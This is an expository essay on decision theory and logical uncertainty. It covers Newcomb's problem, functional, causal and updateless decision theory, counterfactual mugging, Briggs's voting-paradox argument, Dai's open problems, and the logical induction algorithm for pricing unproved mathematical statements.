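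Schwarz wonders why they chose such a difficult kind of supposition. Fiona could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility because some agents do. He notes that Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* contain similar proposals. Such a version might avoid impossible suppositions, but it would still need a criterion for when two agents are of the same kind.

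### Has anyone shown that FDT is right?

The title of a newsletter essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), combines two complaints that MacAskill and Schwarz also make: FDT is too incomplete to have definite consequences, and the consequences it does seem to have are bad. More research could fix the incompleteness. MacAskill thinks that, with a great deal of work, somebody might explain when one process depends on another in the way FDT requires. He doesn't think this would rescue the theory, because any version would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

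Whether that counts against FDT depends on how we judge a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dominance is not a neutral test, because every method of imagining the alternatives has its own version of dominance. Carl holds the prediction fixed when he compares his options, so he thinks that taking both boxes dominates. If we instead hold fixed the link between the prediction and his choice, taking both boxes makes him worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer to ask which agents get the most utility.

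Schwarz makes the same kind of argument about utility. Of two people who are each looking at a full transparent box, the one who also takes the $1,000 does better, but the one-boxer may do better if we compare their whole lives, including which boxes they get to look at. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, but Schwarz thinks the reading of "fair" that favors FDT was made to fit it. In Kwa's reconstruction, people become deconfused when they decide that utility under one's priors matters more than dominance, but a two-boxer can understand everything Fiona does and still reject that decision.

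Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed a single right answer but haven't established it. Their proposal made progress on the confusion by identifying an assumption about what a choice determines, which both sides can now debate directly. People who doubt the answer to the Monty Hall problem can test it by playing a hundred rounds, but a hundred rounds of Newcomb's problem would not settle the dispute, because both sides already agree about how much money each kind of player would win.

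## Decision theory with several correct answers, or none

Carl and Eve agree about who gets rich but disagree about which boxes to take, so they may be answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* gives this as the reason academic decision theorists and LessWrong's writers have argued for so long without settling anything. It quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who attributes much of the academics' lack of interest in LessWrong's theories to a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean.

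### Acts, policies and designs

Someone standing in front of the boxes can ask which act is best now, someone who has yet to meet a predictor can ask which policy is best to have, and an engineer can ask which agent is best to build. Schwarz calls it standard lore that being rational can leave people worse off. For example, paying may be the best act for someone who is already being blackmailed, though they would have been better off with a reputation for refusing.

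Counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov published on LessWrong in 2009, separates acts from policies more sharply. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid her $100 if it had landed tails. If it lands tails, she asks you for the $100. The coin has landed tails, she has explained the rules, and you will never meet her again.

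Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and gets you nothing. Carl and Eve both refuse. A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) pays, because she goes on judging policies as she did before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes her as acting as if she were all her copies at once. Her decision affects the world where the coin landed heads as well as the one where it landed tails, and she gives the two equal weight even after learning which one she is in. Fiona pays as well. The formula for functional decision theory (FDT), unlike the other two, does not condition on what she has observed.

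Fiona also paid the driver who rescued her from the desert, but being someone who would pay had saved her life. People who pay in counterfactual mugging get nothing in return, because they would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads. This makes it unclear what the argument from riches supports. People who would pay average $4,950 more than people who would refuse among everyone who meets the predictor, but the refusers are $100 richer among those who saw tails. We have to know whether we are judging policies or acts before we can decide which group to look at.

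Much of the disagreement, though not all, goes away once we distinguish the best act, which is to refuse, from the best policy, which is to pay. Carl would gladly bind himself to pay if he heard about the game before the toss, and Fiona agrees that paying leaves her $100 poorer.

But the theories also disagree about policies and designs. Suppose Carl and Fiona each finish programming a robot on 1 March, and it will later face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examines the robot on 2 March, they both want it to take one box. If she instead studied the programmer in February and filled the boxes then, Carl makes his robot take both, because he thinks his program can't affect what is in them. Fiona makes hers take one, because she thinks the prediction depended on the reasoning she is now doing. They now disagree about which program would leave its owner with more money, rather than about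 what is rational. They agree on the design only if the robot is programmed before the predictor gathers her evidence.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory (EDT), argues that two-boxers can't limit their reasoning to single acts either. Schwarz sets out the argument in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The simplest argument for taking both boxes is that you shouldn't choose an act that you know makes you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of choices.

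A side bet shows how causal decision theory (CDT) can violate the principle for sequences. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, Carl must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that she was right wins $25,000 if she was and loses $75,000 if she wasn't. Betting that she was wrong wins $75,000 if she was and loses $25,000 if she wasn't. Carl expects the opaque box to be empty, takes both boxes, and is then 99% sure that she predicted this. He bets that she was right, for an expected gain of $24,000. But a different sequence of choices would have paid more whatever the box contained.

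| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both, back the predictor | $926,000 | $26,000 |
| Take one, bet against her | $975,000 | $75,000 |

Carl can answer that he never chose a sequence. When he picked the boxes, he couldn't fix his later bet, and by the time he bet, he could no longer change his choice of boxes. That seems a fair description of his position, but it weakens the argument from dominance. That argument sounded decisive because it seemed to need no assumptions about what sort of thing we are choosing.

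### Two games, or two meanings of "if"

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, claim that one-boxers and two-boxers describe different games. Let y be your choice and g the predictor's guess. The laws of probability give two ways to break down the probability of any combination of the two:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Fearful, their one-boxer, uses the first line. The predictor controls P(g | y), which describes how well her guesses match each choice, and Fearful controls P(y). If her guesses always match, he does best by making sure he takes one box. Realist, the two-boxer, uses the second line. The predictor controls only P(g), and Realist controls P(y | g), which he sets without regard to her guess. Taking both boxes then earns him $1,000 more than taking one, whatever P(g) is. Each maximises expected utility in the game he thinks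 he is playing, so Wolpert and Benford see no conflict between maximising expected utility and dominance.

Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box, and equally often about people who take both. You try to choose freely in Realist's sense, by taking one box with probability ¾ whatever she has guessed. Since your choice is independent of her guess, the probability that she guessed "one box" must be the same whichever you take. But given her accuracy, that probability is 99% if you take one box and 1% if you take both. The same contradiction arises at any accuracy above 50%, unless you are certain to make one particular choice. Philosophers had put a lot of effort into whether the predictor is perfect, which Wolpert and Benford call a red herring. They also show that nothing changes if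 she makes her "prediction" after you choose.

In the version published in a philosophy journal, Wolpert and Benford (2013) say that pointing out the two structures resolves the paradox. That seems too strong, because you still don't know which game you are in. They show that if you could pick the game first, you should pick Realist's when the probability that the predictor guessed "one box" is above 0.999, because taking both boxes is then worth more than $1,000,000, and Fearful's otherwise. But nobody offers you this choice. Two-boxers will say it is Realist's game because the boxes are sealed, and one-boxers will say it is Fearful's because of the predictor's record. The model also has only two variables, the choice and the guess, so it cannot represent FDT's proposal that both depend on a third, the output of a decision procedure. Benford, who had worked with William Newcomb, reports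 that Newcomb asked "why fight a God-like being?" and would have taken one box himself.

In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981), the philosopher Terence Horgan attributed the ambiguity to the word "if". He started from David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds, roughly, when B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. But people can judge similarity in different ways. Lewis discussed an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. One answer is that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse, because he is furious. Another is that Jack would help, because Jim is too proud to ask so soon after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel. Both answers are sensible, but the first holds the quarrel fixed and the second holds Jim's pride fixed.

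Suppose you are about to take both boxes and the opaque box is empty. On what Horgan called the standard reading, we hold the past fixed, so if you took one box you would get nothing. On the backtracking reading, we hold the predictor's success fixed, so if you took one box she would have foreseen it and you would get $1,000,000. Each statement is true on its own reading, and Carl and Fiona's argument about their robots was about which reading to use.

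Horgan argued in 1981 that people facing Newcomb's problem should act on the backtracking reading, since those who do so almost always become millionaires. By 1985, in *Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate*, he had concluded that neither side could establish its reading without assuming it. A two-boxer can reply to his earlier argument that "If you acted on the backtracking reading, you would get a million" is itself a counterfactual. On the standard reading, it is false whenever the box is empty, and acting on the backtracking reading costs $1,000 whatever the box contains. The two-boxer's own argument has the same problem, because it assumes the standard reading. So Horgan found two right answers to the question of what would happen, and no neutral way to decide which should guide action.

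Chris Leong, writing about counterfactuals on LessWrong, explains where the readings come from. A complete description of a deterministic world, including the agent in it, is consistent with only one action, so asking what the agent should do has a trivial answer. To get a real decision problem, Leong says, we have to erase some information so that several actions are consistent with what is left. In Newcomb's problem, we could erase which boxes the agent takes and what the opaque box contains, but keep the fact that the prediction matches the choice. Then the agent either takes one box and gets $1,000,000 or takes both and gets $1,000, so it should take one. If we instead keep the contents and erase the fact that the prediction matches, the agent should take both. On this view, a counterfactual doesn't require supposing anything impossible, because the remaining information is consistent.

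Leong argued that a rule for what to erase would give us the counterfactuals without further work, whereas an approach that allows inconsistent actions still has to say which of them count as options. Abram Demski replied that the agent's own program determines which actions it considers. He also thought that there are so many ways to erase information that Leong had hardly reduced the problem, and that it was unclear how much a rule for erasing would accomplish.

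Their disagreement is clearest over Demski's example of a predictor who cooks you only meals that she predicts you will eat. She serves you a pudding you hate. Since she is never wrong, you will eat it, so by Leong's account the problem as stated is trivial. Demski thinks you should be someone who refuses, so that she would never have cooked it, and that "you would refuse the pudding" can be literally true of a person who never gets served one. Leong captures the same idea with programs, which can output "refuse" for an input that represents being served pudding, even if no program that does so could ever be in that situation.

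Demski wants an agent that can work out its own counterfactuals from inside the world. Leong first wants to know what it means for an outside judge to say that the agent chose well, and he allows that the concept of a good decision may dissolve on close inspection.

### One theory for every agent

The commenter who complained about the search for a single right answer wanted a debate about whether one decision theory could work for every possible agent in every possible universe. If "work" means "earn the most", no theory can. For any theory, there is a possible universe where an inspector reads every agent's mind and gives $1,000,000 to each one that does not follow that theory, so agents that follow it miss out on the money whatever they do.

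This doesn't rule out a correct theory. The inspector could also fine everyone who believes 7 is prime, and 7 would still be prime. But Lewis defended two-boxing in much the same way, by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Anyone who thinks one-boxers' wealth counts in their favour has to explain why the inspector's fines don't count against the people who are fined.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit the comparison to fair problems, in which an agent's outcome depends only on her behaviour and not on how she chooses it. The inspector's game is unfair because he looks at how she chooses, which Newcomb's predictor ignores. They concede that no theory is best in every scenario, but hope for one that does at least as well as every rival on fair problems.

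Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they have no satisfactory definition of fairness, and they give a problem case for the one they use. Somebody keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on what a player does, yet Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve may win. They reply that we should compare Fiona's result with Carl's in a game where players must act differently from a copy of Carl. That seems the right comparison, but they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another.

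The restriction assumes more or less depending on which behaviour counts. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that followers of EDT and CDT would choose to imitate a follower of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, on a large class of problems. One can define this class broadly or narrowly.

| What the payoff may depend on | Example | What earns the most on average |
|---|---|---|
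| the act and its effects | buying lunch | EDT, CDT or FDT |
| also, predictions of the act | Newcomb's problem | taking one box |
| also, what you would do in situations that never arise | counterfactual mugging | paying on tails |
| also, how you reach decisions | the inspector | no single theory |

A defender of CDT can stop after the first row, and Yudkowsky and Soares stop after the third. Including more kinds of problem gives FDT an advantage, since a theory that does best on the wider class does as well as any rival on the narrower one. Someone choosing a general-purpose method for an agent that will meet predictors therefore has good reason to include the extra problems. A two-boxer can accept all of this and still deny that average earnings measure whether an act is rational. So the claim that the top earner on fair problems is the rational agent begs the question, though the restriction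 to fair problems doesn't by itself.

Even average earnings do not always favour one-boxers. Wei Dai, who invented UDT in 2009, describes a population made up mostly of agents who follow UDT or timeless decision theory, with a few followers of CDT among them. Nobody can tell who is who. They are randomly paired for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs from Fiona's game against her copy, suppose that one agent in ten follows CDT. Fiona's kind cooperate, because they expect a like-minded partner nine times in ten, and earn an average of $900,000. Carl's kind defect, and earn

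0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000.

If asked why she isn't rich, Fiona can say that she was never in a position to defect alone, because every agent like her would have defected too and they would all have ended up with $1,000. Agents like Carl do better only because they are rare and nobody can identify them. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that we can find the best theory by looking at whose followers have the most money. Dai leaves open what the example implies.

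### Votes among future selves

So far, each theory has had trouble with examples that its opponents chose. Briggs's argument is that no theory could have avoided such trouble.

The argument uses problems like Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in the 1970s. Death, an excellent predictor, has written down the city where he expects to find you tomorrow. You can stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus. If you decide on either city, you have reason to think that Death will be there, so you would be better off in the other. CDT's advice depends on where you think Death will be, which depends on where you think you will go, so the advice changes as soon as you follow it.

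Abelard Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory*, describes a version of Death in Damascus in which you would much rather die in Aleppo, among friends. Suppose dying in Aleppo is worth 100, dying in Damascus 0, surviving in Aleppo 1,100 and surviving in Damascus 1,000. Staying in Aleppo seems clearly right, and EDT recommends it because 100 is better than 0. CDT recommends it only if your probability that Death will be in Aleppo is no more than 55%. If you are almost sure that you will stay, and therefore that Death will be there, CDT recommends leaving.

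Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, designed a theory to handle such cases while staying close to CDT. In simplified form, his benchmark theory compares each option's value with the average value of all the options, using the beliefs you would have if you had chosen that option. Someone who had chosen Aleppo would expect Death there, so Aleppo would be worth 100 and Damascus 1,000, which puts Aleppo 450 below the average of 550. For someone who had chosen Damascus, Aleppo would be worth 1,100 and Damascus 0, which puts Damascus 550 below the same average. The theory therefore recommends Aleppo, as it should. It also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

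Podgorski then adds a third city, Babylon, that nobody has any reason to visit.

| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |

The average in the first column is now 400, so Aleppo falls 300 short. The average in the second column is 200, so Damascus falls 200 short. Babylon falls 700 short. Benchmark theory now recommends Damascus, although we have only added an option that is never better than staying in Aleppo. In another of Podgorski's cases, the theory requires you to choose an option that is never better than the alternatives and sometimes worse.

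R. A. Briggs, in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), explains why EDT, CDT and benchmark theory all have counterexamples. Briggs treats a decision rule as a voting rule. The candidates are your options, and the voters are your possible future selves, one for each option you could choose. Each self ranks the options using what she learns about the world from her choice. Briggs's result concerns two conditions a good rule should meet.

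- The Pareto condition: if every future self prefers option A to option B, the rule ranks A above B.
- Self-sovereignty: how the rule ranks A against B depends only on the preferences of the self who chose A and the self who chose B.

The Pareto condition is a form of dominance. Self-sovereignty keeps a self who went to Babylon from influencing the choice between Aleppo and Damascus. EDT violates the Pareto condition in Newcomb's problem, where both future selves can see that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. CDT violates self-sovereignty because it averages over all the selves, weighted by how likely you now think each choice is. Benchmark theory counts only the right selves, but sometimes goes against all of them.

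Suppose you may take one of three boxes, and what each contains depends on a nearly perfect predictor's prediction of your choice. This case shows that no rule can rank the options in every case and meet both conditions.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $1,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Take B | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Take C | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Under self-sovereignty, only the preferences of the selves who chose A and B count when the rule compares A with B. The self who chose A sees the first column and prefers A, which pays $1,000 against nothing. The self who chose B sees the second column and also prefers A, which pays $2,000 against $1,000. If the self who chose C agreed with them, the rule would have to rank A above B. Her preferences don't count here, so the rule must rank A above B even though she disagrees. The same reasoning puts B above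 C and C above A. No ranking can do all three, just as no candidate could satisfy every majority in the election with three voters.

In a LessWrong discussion of Briggs's paper, one reader suggested that voting paradoxes tend to disappear once voters say how strongly they prefer each candidate, and future selves can do this through their utilities. Another replied that Briggs's result also applies to theories that use this information. It doesn't help in the three-box game because the two selves whose preferences count in each comparison agree with each other, so there is no conflict for the strength of their preferences to resolve. Another objection was that the two conditions cannot distinguish CDT from "evil CDT", which always picks the worst option. That is true, but Briggs offers them as necessary conditions for a good theory, and the proof doesn't require them to be sufficient. Someone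 else dismissed the paper as an attempt to solve in English what becomes trivial in a programming language, but the three-box game would contain the same cycle if it were written as a program.

As with Arrow's theorem, people can disagree about which condition to give up. A one-boxer never accepted the Pareto condition, and can say that future selves who wish they had taken the extra $1,000 are mistaken about what they could have had. Podgorski allows an added option to change how the others compare. His theory compares options in pairs and chooses by the overall results. In the three-box game, every box wins one comparison and loses one, so the results give no reason to prefer any of them. The theorem therefore shows only that there is no right answer for someone who insists on a ranking and on both conditions.

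Briggs also says the result has limited practical importance. The defence of EDT that appeals to an agent's awareness of her own cravings covers a wide range of situations, where EDT, CDT and benchmark theory all do everything we want. Most decisions are like elections in which every voter has the same preferences, so any plausible rule gives the same result.

### Whether there are facts about rational choice

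People arguing about decision theory mostly assume that there are facts about which acts are rational. Ben Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, points out that this assumption fits poorly with the views of many LessWrong writers, who tend to doubt that there are facts about what people should do beyond facts about what they want and what would get it for them. Yet these writers put great effort into finding the right decision theory. If there are no facts about what is rational, neither "you should take one box" nor "you should take both" states a fact, and calling Carl's theory incorrect is the same kind of mistake as calling it correct.

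Defenders of MIRI's approach can avoid the difficulty by asking which way of making decisions gets the most utility. That question is about what happens, so answering it requires no special facts about rationality. But "gets" has the ambiguity that Horgan found in "if", and somebody still has to choose whether to average over everyone who meets the predictor or only over those who saw tails. One defender claims only that success is a coherent and reasonable standard for decision theorists to adopt. People can accept that claim without believing in facts about rational choice, but a two-boxer can decline to adopt the standard without making an error.

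Richard Ngo raised a different doubt in *Realism about rationality* (2018), which uses "realism" in another sense. He asked whether rationality is more like momentum, which a simple exact theory describes, or like an organism's fitness, a useful idea that depends on messy details of the environment. He listed belief in an ideal decision theory as one sign of the mindset he was questioning. Someone could believe there are facts about what each of us should do and still expect them to be too messy for any formula like those for EDT, CDT and FDT. That would explain why every exact theory has counterexamples, but another possible explanation is that nobody has found the right theory yet.

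The best reply to anyone who thinks careful definitions have settled Newcomb's problem is that you still have to take one box or two. Everybody may agree that taking both is the best act and taking one is the best policy, or that one reading of "if" favours taking both and another favours taking one. You would still need to know which to act on, and that looks very much like the question you started with.

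The remaining question may still have no right answer. A hungry person choosing between two identical apples must take one, but neither is the right one. The comparison is imperfect, because the apples don't differ in any way she cares about, whereas Carl and Fiona care about money and their two choices pay different amounts. But they want money equally, and wanting it doesn't determine what to hold fixed when they compare the choices. Nor does their agreement on the facts show that their disagreement is merely verbal, since, as Chalmers warned, "ought" may be too basic for that test.

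Nozick, who first published the problem, later proposed a way to act without choosing between the theories. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he noticed that people's confidence changes with the amounts. Many two-boxers would leave the transparent box if it held only $1, and many one-boxers would waver if it held $900,000. He suggested giving each theory a weight and adding up the weighted values the theories assign to each action. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time and $1,000 in the transparent box, EDT favours one box by $979,000 and CDT favours both by $1,000. You should then take one box if EDT's weight is more than about 0.1%. With $900,000 in the transparent box, EDT favours one box by only $80,000, and EDT's weight must exceed about 92%.

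Nozick thought that both ways of reasoning were legitimate and that each deserved some weight, not only as a hedge against being wrong about which theory is correct. His proposal is therefore an example of the view that there are several right answers. But someone has to set the weights, and people could repeat the original argument over what they should be. The method also assumes that a dollar of causal value is worth the same as a dollar of evidential value.

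### Dai's open problems

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai says that MIRI presented FDT to philosophers in the wrong way, and might have attracted more interest by describing this line of work as the discovery of new problems instead of as a clear advance. Philosophers used to have one large open problem, the choice between EDT and CDT, and he thinks they now have many. He isn't sure that UDT is even on the right track.

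Several of his problems bear on whether one theory could suit every agent. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code and its inputs as strings of symbols, so the agent can treat the link between its decision and someone else's as a well-defined mathematical question. People have no such access to themselves. Even if UDT were exactly right for a program, it would not show a person how closely her choice is tied to a predictor's guess. Dai asks how people are supposed to reason about this.

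People also seem to have what Dai calls indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now". Suppose that a selfish woman is about to be copied, and that one copy will be able to give up $1 so that the other receives $100. Before the copying, she may become either of them, so she wants the first copy to give up the dollar. Afterwards, the first copy cares about herself and would rather keep it. If the woman could edit her future values, she would remove this selfishness. UDT avoids the conflict by assuming that an agent's values concern the world as a whole and never single out one copy. Dai doesn't think this tells people who have indexical values what to do about those values.

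UDT makes a similar move with anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to believe when the number of observers like you depends on the facts in question. Philosophers disagree about the right probabilities, and UDT treats their approaches as different preferences about how much each possible copy of you matters. Dai suspects that this may only sidestep the problem, and he wants to know where the preferences would come from.

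Problems with several agents get harder too. An agent that benefits from fixing its policy early has a reason to fix it before its rivals do. It might, for example, resolve to start a ruinous war with anyone who doesn't hand over 99% of their resources, hoping the others will foresee this and give in. If they all make the same resolution, they all fight. Agents who can predict one another can commit without waiting for any event, so the race extends into what Dai calls logical time, where the order depends on whose reasoning takes account of whose. One idea is for an agent to choose a policy as if it hadn't yet worked out even the mathematical facts about the others' behaviour, but Dai says it isn't clear how to make that work.

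Dai wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the problems on his list. By Soares's test, people who can state these problems may still be less confused than people who could only argue about which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, since they can say what a theory would have to explain. By then Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them.

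## Probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent that treats another agent's behaviour as a mathematical question, as in some of Dai's problems, often has to act before it can work out the answer. It then needs something like a probability for a statement it has neither proved nor refuted. Researchers call uncertainty about such statements logical uncertainty. Nate Soares lists logical induction, MIRI's method for handling it, among the organisation's successes at deconfusion.

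*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) introduces the problem with a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. The output might depend on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case no amount of thinking will tell you what it is. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, you could find the answer by thinking for longer.

If you haven't computed a particular decimal digit of pi, one in ten seems a sensible probability that it is a 7, since there are ten possible digits and you have no reason to favour any of them. But mathematics already determines the digit, and the axioms of probability require certainty about anything that follows from logic alone. On that view, the only permissible probabilities are 0 and 1.

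### Why a coherent reasoner knows every theorem

A reasoner is coherent if its probabilities obey the axioms of probability. The axioms require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the reasoner must be just as sure of that. The same argument works for every theorem, however long its proof.

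The usual defence of the axioms leads to the same requirement. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who violates the axioms will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose you haven't noticed that 91 is 7 × 13, and you give "91 is prime" a probability of 30%. You should then be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if 91 is prime. Anyone who knows the factors can sell you the ticket and keep your money. As Ellery Eells observed in 1990, the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that you don't. By this argument, ordinary ignorance of mathematics is irrational.

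One response, which Ian Hacking explored in 1967, is to apply the rule about implication only after somebody has proved that A implies B. This permits a probability of one in ten for the digit of pi, but it also permits 95%, because it doesn't determine what to believe before there is a proof.

Another drawback of requiring full coherence is that no program can compute the probabilities. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam placed on a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and so should include arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible to us, ideally by computation. Suppose we give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and less to every falsehood. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would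 also let us define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. So no formula defines them, and therefore no program computes them. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker framework based on what the axioms prove instead of on what is true. Arithmetic can define some of the resulting probabilities, but still no program can compute them.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of a Dutch book but limit what the bookmaker can do. They imagine a machine that slowly publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A reasoner posts a price for every sentence and has to buy and sell shares at those prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%.

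A trader is a program that produces orders each day in response to the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵.

We can't measure a trader's success by waiting for its shares to pay out, because the machine will never prove or refute some sentences. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only on proof would predict whether a sentence is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every "world", a way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the published theorems and the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. The machine then proves "A or B", though it will never prove either one. At least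 one sentence is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader has made at least $5.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the machine publishes a proof on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From then on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents every day, with no limit on the total.

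The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is called a logical inductor. A logical inductor can still lose 30 cents by betting that 91 is prime, but it can't forever repeat a kind of mistake that an efficient program could profit from at limited risk.

This is why the criterion favours a probability of one in ten for digits of pi. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements that some distant digit is a 7 at 30 cents. A trader can sell one share in each statement and pay out $1 about one time in ten, making an average profit of 20 cents per share. To limit its losses, the trader waits for the machine to settle earlier statements before selling more shares. Its profits grow without limit unless the price falls towards 10 cents. If the price stayed too low, another trader could profit by buying.

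### How the algorithm sets prices

It isn't obvious that any program can meet the criterion, because prices depend on what traders do and traders respond to prices. Consider a sentence that says its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price.

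Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys this sentence at 40 cents and sells it at 60 must do neither at some price in between. With this restriction, their algorithm can set prices on day n in three steps.

1. It takes the first n programs from a list that includes every efficient trader. For each whole number b, it makes a version of each program that can't lose more than $b.
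2. It combines all these versions into one large trader, giving the version of program k with budget $b a weight of 1/2^(k+b).
3. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

The weights ensure that the large trader can never lose more than $2. But if any efficient trader could gain without limit, the large trader could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.

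Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist. The theorem implies that any continuous rule for adjusting a finite list of prices between $0 and $1 leaves at least one list unchanged, provided the rule keeps prices in that range. Their rule raises the price of whatever the large trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, without going above $1 or below $0. If the rule leaves the prices unchanged, the large trader must be buying only at $1 and selling only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to such prices by trying one list of fractions after another.

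The large trader gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds $1. Therefore, neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, with $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence the axioms refute. If the axioms don't decide a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. An inductor that received proofs from the ZFC axioms would therefore never become certain about the continuum hypothesis, assuming the axioms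 are consistent.

Another theorem is that if an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the machine won't prove that theorem until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had a proof.

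Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general. A logical inductor learns to expect that the output for each new input will be one of these three, long before the program finishes running. It also learns to give the three outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, even when it can't predict which will occur.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of pi at positions that grow so quickly that the machine falls further and further behind in computing them. They prove that the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided no efficient method can use the market's prices to pick out digits that are 7 more or less often than one time in ten. That condition is plausible, but nobody has proved even that a tenth of all the digits of pi are 7s. Once the machine works out a digit, the price of the statement about it goes to $0 or $1.

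One in ten is therefore a good probability before the calculation, and the axioms are right about where beliefs should end up. These intuitions seemed to conflict because of a hidden assumption that beliefs must be coherent at every moment, not only in the limit. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning.

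An impressive number of properties follow from one criterion, but several hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that people may disagree about how well these meet the original goals.

They also show that no method could have all 17. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should become certain of a true generalisation as it sees more and more instances. A logical inductor doesn't do this for the slow program. It becomes nearly certain about each new output, but its probability for "the output is always 0, 1 or 2" stays below some number less than 1, because the axioms don't prove it. No computable method can both meet Gaifman's requirement and be coherent in the limit.

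### How many right answers?

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls logical induction "one answer" to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. That description seems right, because many different algorithms meet the criterion and can assign different probabilities on any given day.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. So one logical inductor might give a 10% probability today to the 87,653rd digit being a 7, while another gives it 95%. The criterion constrains how an endless series of such guesses should turn out, but not what probability to give this digit now.

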